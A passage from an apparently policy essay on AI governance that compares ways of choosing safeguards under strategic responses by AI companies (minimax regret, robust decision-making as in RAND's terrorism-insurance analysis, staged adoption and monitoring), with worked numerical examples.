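|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Cap | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Institutional defence | 12 | 10 | 9 |

The tax scores highest if nobody adapts, the cap under the expected response, and the institutional defence in the worst case. These scores assume an unusually sturdy institution, such as several audit bodies that no one person can dismiss. A board like OpenAI's in 2023 would lose far more in the worst case.

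A government that cannot say how likely each column's assumption is could use minimax regret. A safeguard's regret under an assumption is the best score in that column minus the safeguard's score. The rule selects the safeguard whose largest regret is smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the rule's use in climate economics and notes that maximin often leads to decisions that are too conservative.

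| | Regret with no adaptation | Regret with expected adaptation | Regret with worst-case adaptation | Largest of all three | Largest of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cap | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Institutional defence | 18 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 5 |

The rule selects the tax if all three columns count, but it selects the cap if the evaluator leaves out the first column because powerful actors will certainly respond. Including a static estimate can therefore distort the choice even when it is only one scenario among several. Here it penalises the cap for doing worse than the tax when nobody avoids tax.

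The result also depends on which safeguards are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth safeguard that scores 13 in every column. With all three columns included, the tax's largest regret rises from 7 to 11, while the cap's stays at 10. The rule now ranks the cap above the tax, even though the new proposal itself loses, with a largest regret of 17. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding proposals that nobody intends to adopt.

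Minimax regret also weights points equally across columns. Choosing the institutional defence over the cap loses 5 points under the expected response and gains 4 in the worst case. That may be a good trade if those 4 points determine whether elections continue, and answering Sunstein's two questions requires this kind of judgement.

### Robust decision-making

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision-making, a method that depends less on a single formula. Analysts model a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail, change the plan, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of assumptions, even if another plan would do better under the most likely ones.

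The research organisation RAND used the method in an American debate about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002, Congress passed a law promising that the government would bear part of insurers' losses from very large attacks if the insurers offered cover again. When Congress considered renewing the law in 2007, a central question was whether it saved taxpayers money.

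The answer depended partly on what a future Congress would do. Without the law, many owners might be uninsured when an attack happened, and Congress might compensate them anyway. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND instead let compensation vary from nothing to all of the uninsured losses, and ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities.

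The two most important of these were the share of losses that Congress would cover and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in damage. The law saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both. Lempert and colleagues report that the two agencies would also have reached this conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. In effect, the agencies had made a static evaluation that treated the government's own behaviour as fixed.

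Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues, who work on the method themselves, say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have renewed the law without it. The reversal of the agencies' conclusion is more useful evidence, because it shows how much one unexamined assumption about behaviour can affect a conclusion.

The same approach can turn the table of scores into a question about how likely the worst case is. If the expected response and the worst case are the only possibilities, and the worst case has probability *w*, the cap scores 15 − 10*w* on average and the institutional defence scores 10 − *w*. The institutional defence is therefore better only if *w* is above about 56%, so officials who disagree about whether *w* is 10% or 40% can still agree on the cap. If they count worst-case points double, the threshold falls to about 38%, and their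 disagreement affects which safeguard they should choose.

Researchers still use robust decision-making in climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it across several climate-economy models without deciding how likely each is to be right. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposes using similar methods for AI. However, if the model leaves out repeal, a safeguard can look robust in thousands of runs and still be repealed after the next election.

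### Whether demanding tests delays useful rules

A government could spend years on this kind of testing while AI companies grow richer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that asking for too much evidence before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. AI companies disclose information selectively and fund much of the research. The paper compares some calls for more evidence to those the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used to delay regulation.

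The argument is about evidence that AI is dangerous, but it also applies to evidence that a safeguard works. Since any search can miss a loophole, an opponent of the safeguard can always ask for another test. Requiring safeguards to survive every conceivable response would block all safeguards.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce knowledge. Their 15 suggestions include registering advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that the main downside of a badly placed registration threshold is some unnecessary paperwork.

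The researchers they criticise say that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The two sides are closer on substantive rules than their rhetoric suggests, and differ more over whether governments should use the law to get the missing information.

Process rules can still provoke harmful responses. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's written concerns may turn up in court. A law that makes companies hand over their safety documents could therefore lead them to write fewer. Casper and colleagues would require specific documents and let courts compare a developer's records with those of its rivals. A small team could spend a few weeks looking for obvious ways around such a requirement, which is reasonable testing for a rule that is cheap and easy to change.

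Adaptive tests can speed up a decision. Sunstein notes that if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can adopt it without knowing the probabilities. If the $150 million estimate already accounts for the most damaging plausible response, further testing might improve the rule but is not needed to justify it.

For other rules, the case for waiting depends on how quickly a legislature would fix its mistakes. Suppose a flawed rule provides 6 units of protection a year and a repaired one provides 10. Two years of testing before adoption would find the flaw. Waiting loses 12 units over those two years, while adopting now loses 4 units a year from the third year until the legislature repairs the rule. Adopting now is better if the repair comes in less than five years. Waiting for the tests is better if the repair would take ten years, or if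 the flaw could let someone take power permanently.

People who want strong limits on AI also disagree about whether weak rules are worth having. Supporters say that even light reporting duties reveal dangerous incidents, build expertise in government and make stronger laws easier to pass. Critics reply that campaigning for them takes time and that legislators may conclude they have dealt with the problem. Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, but a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, and the experiments are a poor guide to how legislatures behave.

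Whether a weak rule is useful depends largely on why it is weak. A register that requires little but contains accurate information gives a later government something to build on. A safety standard set too low can be worse than none, as in Laufer and colleagues' model, and an audit that the company controls may reassure the public without protecting it. A weak rule is therefore most useful when it produces information that companies cannot easily distort.

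Waiting can also make the same rule less effective. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that a measure that would succeed early may fail once market structures and habits have hardened. Paz's data come from engineering students who drop out of university, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies. But the survival condition supports the same conclusion for a company that will have more money to spend on repeal in five years than it has now.

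### Learning after a rule takes effect

Some evidence becomes available only after a rule applies to real companies. Companies then spend their own money on avoiding the rule, reveal whether they expect it to last, and may find strategies that modeling and red-teaming missed. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments treat policies as hypotheses to test and revise.

A government could do this by adopting a rule in stages. It could start a tax at a low rate, or apply a reporting duty to the largest companies first, and study the response before going further. For the invented firm, a year of tax at 10% would give the government enough data to calculate that a 25% rate raises the most revenue.

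But the firm can adapt to the trial as well. If it shifts 50% of its profit during the trial year instead of its usual 20%, the government will conclude that *k* is 5, not 2, and that revenue peaks at a 10% rate. The deception raises the firm's costs that year from 9 to 11.25, but saves it 9.75 in every later year that the rate is 10% instead of 25%. With thousands of taxpayers, no single firm could affect the estimate enough to make this worthwhile, but one of a handful of AI companies could. The government could prevent the deception by fixing all the later rates in advance, but then it couldn't use what it learns from the trial to set them.

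Monitoring should cover more than the outcome the rule is meant to change. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) recommends "precautionary monitoring", which means also tracking a wide range of variables that nobody expects to change. For a tax on tokens, these might include subscription prices, the number of chips that companies run abroad, and spending on lobbying. Officials should start collecting the figures before they announce the tax, because companies may respond as soon as they hear about it.

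A Californian water agency's 25-year plan shows how much revision can help. Lempert and colleagues describe how the agency tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and in nearly 120 of them costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. That number fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same early steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if the gap grew too large. Revision would probably help safeguards less, because rainfall does not respond to a water plan and the simulation had no opponents trying to stop the agency from updating the plan.

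Writing a revision date into a law makes it harder for a legislature to ignore the evidence. The terrorism insurance law was due to expire at the end of 2005, and *Issues and Options for Government Intervention in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Arlington and colleagues, 2004) used the deadline to reconsider the government's role. Congress modified the law in 2005. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared the alternatives before the next renewal.

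An expiry date is riskier for a safeguard with powerful opponents, because they can end the safeguard just by blocking a renewal vote. A compulsory review would produce much the same evidence, and the rule would stay in force unless legislators changed it.

Experience is least informative about the rarest and worst events. A limit on military AI might be in place for decades without anyone attempting a coup, and officials would learn little from that time about whether it could stop one. They can learn more from smaller events, such as a leader's request for an exemption, the removal of an inspector, or a commander's refusal to follow an unlawful order.
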